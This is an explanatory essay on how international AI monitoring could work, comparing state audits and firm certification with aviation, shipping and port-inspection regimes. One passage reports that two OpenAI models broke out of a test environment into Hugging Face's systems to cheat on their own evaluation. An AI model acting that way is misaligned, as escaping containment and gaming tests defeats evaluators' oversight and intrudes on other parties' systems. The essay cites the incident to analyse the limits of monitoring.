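# Whether international AI monitoring should audit states or certify firms and projects

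## Who can be checked, and by whom

International AI monitoring means checking, on behalf of many governments, whether AI developers and the states that regulate them follow agreed rules. It is so far mostly a proposal, and mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An international body could examine governments, developers, individual models, or the data centres where developers train them. All of these have precedents in other industries. International officials audit states' aviation authorities, private auditors certify forestry companies, and inspectors visit nuclear sites. The choice matters because a check at one level can miss problems at another. For example, a government can pass a good law but hire nobody to enforce it, and a company with careful procedures can skip them for one model.

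Some rules gain more than others from an international check. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy by four factors: harm that crosses borders, the chance for firms to move to laxer jurisdictions, uneven capacity among governments, and the need for national rules to work together. It places model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, among the areas with strong benefits from internationalisation. A fair example is therefore a rule that developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before releasing it.

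### One rule, from the international standard to the model

No international rule yet obliges AI developers to run any particular test. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and for assessment by outside experts. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. After a summit in New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a vaguer declaration on "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI. It contains no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The International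 Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, plans in its mission statement to work towards common best practices for testing.

The European Union, treated here as a state, already requires some developers to test their models. Under *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models) must evaluate them by standardised protocols and must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that developers should evaluate a model in particular before first placing it on the market. The testers may be the developer's own staff or independent outsiders.

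An outsider can check this link by reading statutes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) did roughly that. Of the twenty, only the EU has binding law that applies across sectors in all four areas surveyed. Japan and Kenya also cover all four areas across sectors, but with no binding law. A reader who checked only whether a jurisdiction had "addressed" each area would rate all three the same.

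The next body to check is the national regulator, which licenses, inspects and penalises firms. The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's AI Office, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At this level, an outsider is checking whether anyone can apply the law rather than what it requires. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts the office's staff at 145, including 38 who work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the projected staff and budget inadequate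 and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The regulator then has to get information from the developer. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. At this stage, an outsider can read test reports and company procedures, but the company wrote most of this material.

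Checking the last link, to the model itself, means testing the model again. *Article 92*, also in the Commission's edition, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office may request access to the model through an API (an interface for sending the model queries from other software) or to the source code. But it may evaluate a model only when the documents have proved insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, so the EU regulator ordinarily relies on documents.

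### Four targets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) draws "a key distinction" between international monitoring of jurisdictions and of firms. Its example of monitoring firms is forestry, where private bodies audit companies and their projects. Its examples of monitoring jurisdictions include aviation and shipping, where UN agencies audit governments to see whether national rules match international standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, also monitors jurisdictions, and it evaluates both their rules and whether authorities carry them out. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave firms and AI projects to domestic regulators.

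The line is useful but a little coarse. A company and one of its models can deserve opposite verdicts, so firm and project need separate names. A treaty inspector's visit to a data centre fits neither side well, because the building may belong to a firm while the duty to open it rests on the state. That makes four targets:

| Target | What the checker examines | Question under the testing rule |
|---|---|---|
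| State | Laws, and the regulator's powers, staff and record of enforcement | Does the law require testing before release, and can the regulator make developers do it? |
| Firm | A company's organisation and procedures | Does the developer have a working process for testing, and can a bad result stop a release? |
| Project | One product, model, training run or site | Did anyone test this model properly, and what did they find? |
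| Facility | A physical place that a treaty opens to inspectors | Is anyone here training a model that nobody has declared? |

A data centre can appear in either of the last two rows. When its owner hires an auditor to confirm that the site meets a security standard, that is project certification. It is a facility inspection if international inspectors come because the data centre's home state (the state with legal authority over a developer or facility) has agreed by treaty to admit them.

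The target of a check is also easy to confuse with the subject of a standard. Trager and colleagues want international standards for data centres and AI firms as well as for regulators, yet under their plan only the state would hold an international certificate. The testing rule would be about models at every level, but the international body might never examine a model itself.

### Auditing, certifying, inspecting, accrediting

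To audit is to compare laws, records or conduct with a set of criteria and report the result. To certify is to issue a formal finding that somebody or something meets a standard. To inspect is to go to a place and look. To accredit is to approve and supervise the bodies that issue certificates. In the forestry scheme that Trager and colleagues use as an example, more than forty organisations certify against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and one body, Assurance Services International, accredits them.

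The question of whether to "audit states or certify firms" combines the choice of whom to check with the separate choice of what the check produces, which may be a published report, a grade, a place on a list, or a certificate. State audits can produce most of these. The aviation agency publishes each state's level of compliance, while the FATF places states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes certifying states, as does *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), under which a state without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips. A state audit that ends in a formal pass or fail is jurisdictional certification. A regulator can also examine a firm in depth without certifying it. When the AI Office evaluates a model under Article 92, it looks for a breach or a risk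 and does not issue the developer a certificate.

The form of the result determines what other people can do with it. A long report may help a regulator improve, but a customs officer deciding whether to admit a product needs a yes or a no. However, a yes or no doesn't show how narrowly somebody passed.

Checkers also differ in where they get their authority. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) separates three settings: a single jurisdiction that imposes duties on companies within its borders, a treaty whose verification body may inspect across the signatory states, and self-regulation, which companies accept under pressure from customers or investors but without a legal mandate. The same model could be tested in any of these settings, but they differ in who may require the test and what happens if the developer refuses.

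The government that insists on checks doesn't have to be the firm's home state, either. As 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the EU's rules also cover foreign companies that supply AI systems to the European market. An American developer can therefore be subject to a European regulator without any treaty between the US and the EU.

### How intrusive a check is

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) rank forms of international monitoring by how intrusive they are. The least intrusive is self-reporting by states, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The AI counterpart would be a register in which developers or governments declare large training runs. The bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering go further by monitoring whether states have adopted good regulations and, in some cases, whether states enforce them. Detecting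 and inspecting large data centres would be more intrusive still. Ho and colleagues compare this in part to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. They expect agreement to become harder to reach with every step.

The scale measures how much an international body intrudes on a state, not how much the checker learns about AI. A private auditor invited by a developer, or a domestic regulator with a right to source code, may learn far more about a model than any international team auditing a state, without infringing the state's sovereignty. Intrusion on the state and intrusion on the firm are separate burdens that fall on different people.

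### Four tests for any check

Monitoring arrangements that work for airlines or timber may fail with frontier AI for any of three reasons. First, only a few companies build the leading models, and they are based in a few countries, so a worldwide programme of state audits would spend much of its effort on countries with no frontier developer. Second, new models appear every few months. Third, training a frontier model takes enormous computing power but running a finished one takes much less, as Trager and colleagues point out, so a stolen copy is useful to many who could never have built it.

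Violations can be hard to detect, as an incident from July 2026 shows. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on their own evaluation. It also reports a complaint from Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. A state audit that month would have found a law in force and a regulator about to gain its powers. Even a check on the developer would have recorded a pass if it verified only that testing took place, because the breach happened during testing.

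The body that makes a monitoring finding need not be the one that acts on it. In aviation, the international agency only audits, and national authorities decide whether to bar a country's airlines. Such a ban is one form of conditional market access, a rule that only certified states, firms or products may trade in a market. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and co-authors, which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their intended effects. This supports tying monitoring findings to trade, although a study of past treaties cannot show how well a trade ban would work on software.

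A state audit needs the consent of governments, and voluntary certification needs the consent of firms. Inspectors at a private data centre need the state's agreement and, in practice, a good deal of cooperation from the company. Ho and colleagues expect states to worry that inspections will reveal secrets to adversaries, and Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Penalties also make acceptance harder, and a penalty on a firm can draw objections from its home state. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

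Certificates and rules can both become outdated. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A certificate for one model does not show whether its successor would pass. Rules are especially likely to become outdated when they rely on a proxy for what they are meant to control. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing the development of models that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train, and added that regulators would have to adjust the figure as algorithms became more efficient. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an older example of a proxy that failed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. It therefore never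 counted as being "in orbit", and even an inspector with perfect information would have found no violation.

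## How civil aviation audits states

Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety standards for international flying, has audited the governments that apply them. By January 2025 its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme had reached 187 of 193 member states. Those 187 oversee 99 percent of international air traffic. The six it had not reached include Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. The programme's record is relevant to AI because Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed AI organisation partly on ICAO.

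ICAO's auditors examine regulators, and ICAO says it does not directly audit the aviation industry. A country with a well-run airline can still do badly in an audit, because the auditors assess whether its government would notice and act if the airline were badly run.

### Questions, findings and follow-up

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight "critical elements". Five cover what the state must set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, a regulator with money and staff, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance for them. In the other three, the regulator licenses airlines and personnel, keeps checking them afterwards, and gets problems fixed.

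Auditors test these elements with a standard list of "protocol questions". The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. ICAO marks each question "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory", unless it does not apply. For example, a state with no aircraft industry skips the questions on designing and building aircraft. The state bears the burden of proof, so if ICAO cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, it issues a finding and marks the question not satisfactory.

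ICAO chooses which states to audit by risk, based on earlier audit results, air traffic volume and progress on known problems. The state submits information through an online platform, and ICAO uses it to decide how many auditors to send and for how long. From 2022 to 2024, ICAO carried out 36 audits and six narrower ones. At twelve audits a year, auditing every member state would take about sixteen years, whereas new frontier AI models appear every few months. States can also ask for delays, and ICAO postponed ten activities at their request in those three years.

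After the audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan for the findings. ICAO closes a finding only after verifying evidence that the state has dealt with every deficiency in it. If the finding concerns a law, a regulation or a written procedure, ICAO's experts can check the documents from headquarters. A team usually has to return to the state to check whether inspectors now carry out their inspections. ICAO made fifteen such visits between 2022 and 2024.

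Since 2013 ICAO has also monitored states between audits. It can send a "mandatory information request", which a state has agreed in advance to answer. If the reply is late, unclear or incomplete, ICAO can issue a finding without visiting the state.

The most serious result is a "significant safety concern". ICAO raises one when a state lets the holder of a licence or approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. Suppose a regulator has certified five airlines without making the checks that the standards require. ICAO would be finding that the regulator has no good grounds for calling the airlines safe, not that any of them is unsafe. ICAO sends the full technical details to that regulator and all other member states, which can then decide whether to restrict flights.

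### The score

ICAO also publishes a percentage for each state, called "effective implementation":

Effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

A state's overall score can obscure how little its regulator does with its powers. Suppose 700 of the 790 questions apply to a hypothetical state, and it satisfies 490 of them, for a score of 70 percent. If 500 of the 700 questions concern the law, regulations, staff and guidance, and the state satisfies 400 of those (80 percent), then it satisfies only 90 of the other 200, which concern licensing, surveillance and fixing problems (45 percent).

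Every question counts the same, so if the state closes 35 findings, its score rises to 75 percent whether they concerned outdated manuals or missing inspections. ICAO partly makes up for this with two other scores. One covers only licensing, surveillance and the resolution of problems, and the other covers "priority" questions with a large effect on operational safety.

The gap in the invented example resembles a real one. These are ICAO's average scores for 159 states:

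| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Regulator's organisation and resources | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

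Scores in the first five rows rose by 9.6 points on average, and those in the last three by 3.7. Governments have found it easier to write rules and train staff than to make airlines and airports fix safety problems. In ICAO's region for western and central Africa, the average for aviation law was 82.6 percent in 2024, above the world average, while the average for resolving safety issues was 35.7 percent. Similarly, a state could pass an AI testing law and open an office to enforce it, but be unable to get a developer to fix the problems that tests reveal.

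A third of member states also have trouble setting up procedures to amend their aviation laws or regulations in time when ICAO's standards change. A state that lacks the staff may delegate some oversight to a regional body or another state, but it remains responsible for the result.

The average across the eight elements rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. In July 2026 ICAO put it at 69 percent for 2025. States were still weak at fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

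### How other governments give the findings force

The largest markets do more than act on ICAO's score when they decide whether to bar a country's airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, sends its own assessors. Like ICAO, they assess the country rather than individual airlines and look at the same eight critical elements, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*.

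The FAA turns its assessment into a pass or a fail, which makes it a working example of jurisdictional certification. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 1 country meets ICAO standards and a Category 2 country does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level, under closer FAA surveillance, but may not expand or change their services. The country's other airlines may not start flying there. Either group can still offer new flights by hiring an aircraft with its crew from an American airline or an authorised airline from a Category 1 country. This exception makes sense if the concern is supervision, because a competent regulator then oversees the aircraft and crew.

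The FAA first assesses a country when one of its airlines applies to fly to the United States or to share flight codes with an American carrier. After that, it decides whether to reassess the country based on risk. A policy statement in the Federal Register (2022) lists the warning signs, which include bad ICAO findings, complaints from other regulators and the time since the last assessment. It also treats ICAO information more than two years old as having limited value. Since 2022, the FAA has frozen a country's US services at current levels as soon as it tells its regulator that a reassessment is coming, so part of the penalty applies before the reassessment is finished.

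The threat of a downgrade can be enough to make a government act. In 2009 India narrowly avoided one over its shortage of inspectors by announcing that it would recruit more, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In January 2014 the FAA did move India to Category 2, which barred its airlines from launching new US services (CAPA, *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight*). The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 (Broderick and Ranson, 2021, *FAA Announces Downgrade Of Mexico's Safety Rating*) and did not return it to Category 1 until September 2023 (AviTrader, 2023). Mexico later gave its regulator more money and 100 new staff to avoid another downgrade (airliners.de, *FAA-Herabstufung*).

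The European Union can ban all of a country's airlines or only one of them. Its list, which dates from 2006, covers flights to, from and over the EU. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reports that the list contained 154 airlines after the June 2026 update. Of these, 126 are banned because the Commission considers the regulators of their 16 home countries inadequate. Another 22 are Russian, and the remaining six are individual airlines with serious safety problems of their own. So about four in five banned airlines are on the list because of a judgement on their government, and a careful airline in one of the 16 countries can be banned for its regulator's failings.

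Passengers add to the pressure. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline.

China uses a different measure, recognising foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them at least match ICAO's minimum standards. Governments can also act on a single event without an audit result. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai in 2015, the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from that airport. All of these measures depend on control over aircraft, which are physical and have to land somewhere. Trager and colleagues concede that software would be harder to control.

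### Kyrgyzstan, 2006 to 2026

Kyrgyz airlines were on the EU's first list of banned airlines in 2006. Ten years later an ICAO audit raised two significant safety concerns about Kyrgyzstan, one in personnel licensing and one in aircraft operations. Uniting Aviation's *Ensuring No Country is Left Behind, resolving significant safety concerns* describes what followed. ICAO's regional office agreed a plan with the government, and from February 2017 ICAO staff and experts from other states made eleven visits. The government rewrote parts of its aviation law and gave the regulator more money, and the regulator hired new inspectors. Fifteen inspectors received classroom and on-the-job training. Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States lent experts, and training organisations in France, Britain and Singapore offered free places on their courses.

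ICAO declared both concerns resolved in May 2019. Kyrgyzstan's score in the two areas had risen from 65 percent to around 72 percent, a modest gain for three years' work, but the concerns were specific failures that an average could easily obscure.

The EU kept its ban for another seven years. An ICAO audit in August 2024 gave Kyrgyzstan a preliminary overall score of 85.76 percent, according to Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan receives high rating in ICAO audit*. The Kyrgyz regulator then suspended the certificates of five airlines to help end the ban, leaving seven airlines in the country, ch-aviation (2026) reports. In June 2026 the EU took every Kyrgyz airline off the list.

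The suspensions are the best sign that the regulator had changed, since it was using its powers to withdraw certificates from its own country's airlines. But it's hard to say how much the ICAO audit contributed. The EU ban had been in place for ten years before the audit without producing a regulator that satisfied ICAO. The audit and the ban might each have done little alone, because the audit identified particular faults and brought in outside help, while the ban gave the government a commercial reason to accept that help.

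Three years is also a long time to leave a risk unresolved when ICAO defines it as immediate. Neighbouring Kazakhstan took longer. ICAO raised two concerns there in 2009, one on airworthiness and one on aircraft operations. ICAO says a visit in 2014 confirmed that the state had resolved the first. The second lasted until May 2016, according to Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan boosts compliance with global aviation standards* (2016).

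### Checks on airlines and aircraft

State audits are only one layer of aviation safety. National regulators certify each airline and each type of aircraft, and the industry also checks itself. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit, which covers an airline's management and controls in areas such as flight operations, maintenance and cargo handling. Airlines that pass go on a public register and must renew their place about every two years. Registration is a condition of IATA membership and voluntary for other airlines.

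IATA's audit can distinguish a good airline from a bad one in the same country, which neither ICAO's score nor an FAA category can do. But the audit is voluntary, so the worst airlines can avoid it, and IATA answers to the airlines it audits. If registered airlines have fewer accidents, the audit may have improved them, or well-run airlines may be more likely to apply.

The US government checks both states and airlines. When an American airline sells seats under its own code on a foreign partner's flights, the partner's country needs a Category 1 rating, and the partner must undergo regular audits under a separate programme. Even a good regulator does not guarantee that an aircraft is safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) blames excessive reliance on manufacturer self-certification in its account of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people.

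### Whether the audits prevent accidents

States tend to score better when ICAO audits them again. Over ten years, scores rose in 50 repeat audits, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3 points. Across all 89, the average gain was 4.9 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that the programme works, but the evidence is rather weak, because 44 percent of the scores fell and because ICAO chooses whom to audit partly by earlier results and by progress on known problems. A state with an unusually bad result would probably do somewhat better next time in any case.

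The FAA's first assessments, up to 1994, found two-thirds of foreign regulators deficient, whereas by 2022 about 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1, the passing grade. Some of that rise may come from weak countries dropping out. The FAA removes countries from its list when their airlines have no US business and their regulators have little contact with the FAA, and countries in Category 2, the failing grade, cannot easily gain US business if their airlines do not already fly there.

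The lists give some reason for suspicion. In 2014 the FAA had 16 of 88 countries in Category 2, and CAPA named Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, the Philippines and Nicaragua among them. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) has only 4 of 84 entries in Category 2. The Philippines has moved up and Bangladesh is still in Category 2, but Ghana, Indonesia and Nicaragua are no longer listed at all, and the 2025 list doesn't show whether they improved before they left.

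Both comparisons measure compliance, which is meant to prevent crashes. Any effect on crashes is hard to measure, partly because fatal accidents are so rare. ICAO counted 4 in 38 million scheduled commercial flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one fatal accident in about 90 years. A country ten times as dangerous would expect one in nine years, and would still have a better than even chance of going five years without one. A single country's crash record is therefore very weak evidence of how good its regulator is. A useful study would have to pool many countries over many years and account for the FAA picking countries for reassessment because they already look risky.

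A downgrade's economic effects are much easier to measure. *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia* examines the FAA's 2019 downgrade using a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups. It then uses a model of trade between Malaysian industries to simulate how the damage spreads beyond aviation. The study bears on whether governments have reason to fear a downgrade, but it does not measure whether Malaysian flights became safer.

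ICAO estimated the audits' effect on accidents by applying the lowest fatal accident rate recorded between 1975 and 1999 to actual traffic up to 2024, then comparing the result with the number of fatal accidents that happened. The actual number is lower, and it has fallen since the audits began. Using the lowest past rate makes the test stricter, but the projection still assumes that without audits flying would have become no safer after 1999 than in its best earlier year, despite new technology and other work by airlines and regulators. The estimate also lacks a comparison group of countries without audits. ICAO credits the audits only "together with other contributing factors", including technology.

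A bolder argument is that the long-term fall in accidents shows that the international regime works. There were 41 accidents in 1944, when governments signed the convention that created ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although traffic had grown enormously.

The 2019 figure depends heavily on which accidents are counted. IATA counted 53, 8 of them fatal, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Global airline safety record improved in 2019* (2020). Claims Journal (2020) reported that the consultancy To70 counted 86 involving large commercial aircraft, 8 of them fatal. The Aviation Safety Network listed 20 fatal airliner accidents, according to data published by Flight Safety Foundation (2020). The figure of 23 is closest to the last count, so it probably refers to fatal accidents only. A fair comparison would use the same definition for 1944.

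Single years are also poor endpoints because the counts fluctuate. The Aviation Safety Network's count for 2019 was twice its count for 2017, and ICAO's broader total rose from 66 accidents in 2023 to 95 in 2024 (ICAO 2025), before falling to 85 in 2025. A wartime year is also an odd baseline for civil flying.

The improvement is still clear, and the raw counts if anything understate it, because a passenger's risk depends on accidents per flight. The world had 38.09 million scheduled departures in 2019, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2022), so 23 accidents would mean about 0.6 per million. The rate in 1944 must have been many times higher.

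The argument fails because it doesn't show that the audits made flying safer. ICAO started them only after 55 of those 75 years had passed. Over the whole period, airlines acquired jet engines, radar and far better navigation, and investigators learned from one crash after another. ICAO's common standards may well have helped spread those lessons, so the argument for the whole international system is stronger than the argument for audits alone. Trager and colleagues, drawing on an interview with a senior British aviation safety official, attribute much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together.

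## How shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies audit states

For their proposed AI organisation, Trager and colleagues also drew on the FATF and on the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that sets safety and pollution rules for ships. Each regime has a feature that ICAO's audit lacks. Officials in foreign ports board ships and detain the dangerous ones, and the FATF gives each country separate sets of grades for its laws and for their results.

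### The IMO's audits

A ship takes the nationality of the state that registers it, its flag state, and that state must make sure the ship meets IMO rules. The IMO audits flag states but doesn't inspect ships. Its Member State Audit Scheme began as a voluntary arrangement in 2006 and became a treaty obligation in January 2016.

Amendments adopted in 2013 and 2014 added the audit obligation to eight treaties. According to the IMO's *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM)* (2026), a party to these treaties must accept periodic audits, help the auditors and act on their findings. The audit standard is a code that the treaties made binding. It covers a state's duties towards its own ships and its duties as a port and coastal state.

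The audited government keeps a good deal of control over the audit. Under the IMO's (2025) revised procedures, an audit cannot begin until the state has signed a memorandum with the IMO's Secretary-General, and the state must approve the members of the audit team. Governments nominate the auditors, who then act for the IMO and must be independent of both their own government and the one they are auditing. They interview officials, watch them work and read documents, with a local official as their guide.

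Auditors record a "finding" when a state breaks a mandatory requirement and an "observation" when it falls short of a recommendation. The state has 90 days to submit a plan for correcting the findings and up to three years to carry it out. After three or four years, the IMO checks whether the corrections worked, normally by reviewing documents.

The IMO planned to complete its first round of mandatory audits in seven years, MarineLink reported early in the round, but it took more than ten. By June 2026 auditors had reached 168 states, or 94 percent of the IMO's members. They repeatedly found gaps in national law, shortages of qualified staff, and poor coordination between the ministries and agencies that share responsibility for shipping.

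Governments have been slow to fix these problems. The IMO concedes that the number of shortcomings "effectively closed remained limited", that some states did not report progress on every finding, and that the scheme had no structured way of dealing with states that failed to follow up. Its Council will now review each state's progress, which adds some diplomatic pressure, but a bad audit still carries no maritime equivalent of an FAA downgrade.

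The public also sees less than in aviation. All member states receive the final report, but the public can read it only if the audited government agreed to that before the audit. The IMO only has to publish a chart that scores the state from 0 to 100 percent in nine areas, such as legislation, enforcement and the supervision of private surveyors. In the IMO's sample chart, the average is 58 percent, but one area scores 20 and another 86. A shipowner or an insurer could learn from such a chart that a government is weak in some area, but not what it did wrong.

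### Who gets audited, and how thoroughly

A second cycle runs from July 2027 to December 2036. States with a good record can have a shorter visit, limited to selected areas, if they average at least 70 percent on three indicators:

- the share of corrective actions from the last audit that the state has completed
- the share of treaty obligations for which its information indicates compliance
- the share of questions about its institutions and procedures that it answers adequately

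A state could complete only 40 percent of its corrective actions and still qualify for the shorter visit if it scored 90 percent on obligations and 85 percent on the questionnaire, because its average would be 71.7 percent. The auditors would still have to examine any area with an unresolved finding, which limits the harm from a shorter visit. But the obligations and questionnaire scores depend mainly on what the state reports about its laws and arrangements, so a well-organised ministry can do well on them without inspecting many ships.

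The order of the IMO's audits is also rather odd, because it ignores the size of a state's fleet. The IMO groups states by the date of their previous audit and, within each group, starts with those that have the most unresolved shortcomings. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run the three largest ship registries, yet the Marshall Islands is scheduled for audit between 2031 and 2033, Liberia between 2033 and 2035, and Panama after July 2035. ICAO, by contrast, considers traffic volume when it chooses which states to audit. An AI body that scheduled audits the way the IMO does might reach the states with frontier developers last.

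Some treaty rules are hard to audit because they require only that equipment or arrangements be "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the flag state's own authority. An auditor can check that the authority made a decision but has little basis for calling it too lenient. At a meeting in July 2026, governments set up a group to list these rules and write guidance on them, according to InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments, 12th Session (III 12)* (2026). A rule that AI developers must test their models "adequately" would be hard to audit for the same reason.

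### Inspecting the ship

Under port state control, a country's officers may board a foreign ship in one of its ports, check its certificates and look at its condition. If they have clear grounds for suspicion, they inspect it in more detail. They can detain a dangerous ship until its owner fixes the defects. They do not need the flag state's consent to the particular inspection.

Nine regional agreements coordinate this work. The oldest, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), covers most European coastal states and Canada. According to its *Port State Control* (2026), its members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found defects in 60 percent of them, and detained the ship in 688 of them (4.18 percent). Fire safety was the largest category of defects, at about 17 percent. The members also banned 19 ships from their ports, mostly after repeated detentions, as in other recent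 years.

These records also allow the Paris MoU to grade flag states without auditing them. It counts each flag's inspections and detentions over three years, then puts the flag on a white, grey or black list. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets two limits:

Black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

White limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections and p is the tolerated detention rate, which the member authorities have set at 7 percent. The z value of 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent certainty that the result is not just luck. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list.

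Panama's ships, for example, had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. Seven percent of that is about 401, and the margin on either side is about 32. Fewer than 369 detentions would put Panama on the white list, and more than 433 would put it on the black list. It had 338, so it is on the white list.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
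| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| India | 45 | 1 | 2.2% | Grey |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

India and South Korea have lower detention rates than Panama but are on a worse list. With only 45 inspections, a single detention keeps India off the white list, because the sample is too small to show with 95 percent certainty that its true detention rate is below 7 percent. A flag can therefore be on the grey list because its record is mediocre or merely because few of its ships have visited. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections are not listed, which helps a registry that has just started selling its flag to substandard ships.

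The white list is also easier to join than it sounds, and 40 of the 69 listed flags are on it. The Paris MoU describes white flags as significantly better than average, but it measures them against the fixed detention rate of 7 percent, and the actual average is now about 4 percent. Panama and Liberia both had above-average detention rates in 2025.

The list a flag state is on counts towards its ships' risk ratings, which affect how often the ships are inspected. Low-risk ships normally go two to three years between inspections, and high-risk ships only about half a year. A ship can be rated low-risk only if its flag state is on the white list and has had an IMO audit. This is one of the few practical rewards for being audited, but the state only has to show that it underwent the audit, whatever the result.

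### What detentions show about flags

In 2013 port officers detained 13.0 percent of the ships they inspected from black-listed flags, 7.6 percent from grey-listed flags and 2.8 percent from white-listed flags, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Issues Report on Port State Control*. Adding up the latest figures by flag gives 16.4, 6.0 and 3.2 percent for 2023 to 2025. The gap is large and has lasted, but part of it arises because flags are black-listed for having many detentions. Officers also choose ships by risk, so the ships they inspect are not a random sample of any fleet.

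About three-quarters of the detained ships in the latest figures flew white-listed flags, because most ships do. A state's grade is therefore weak evidence about any one ship. Similarly, *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) found that differences in detention in the Indian Ocean region depended more on a ship's age and the private company that had surveyed it than on its flag. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), by the same researchers, used Swedish data and found that ships tended to have fewer defects at the next inspection. This suggests that inspections lead owners to make repairs, although, as with repeat ICAO audits, an unusually bad first result would tend to improve anyway.

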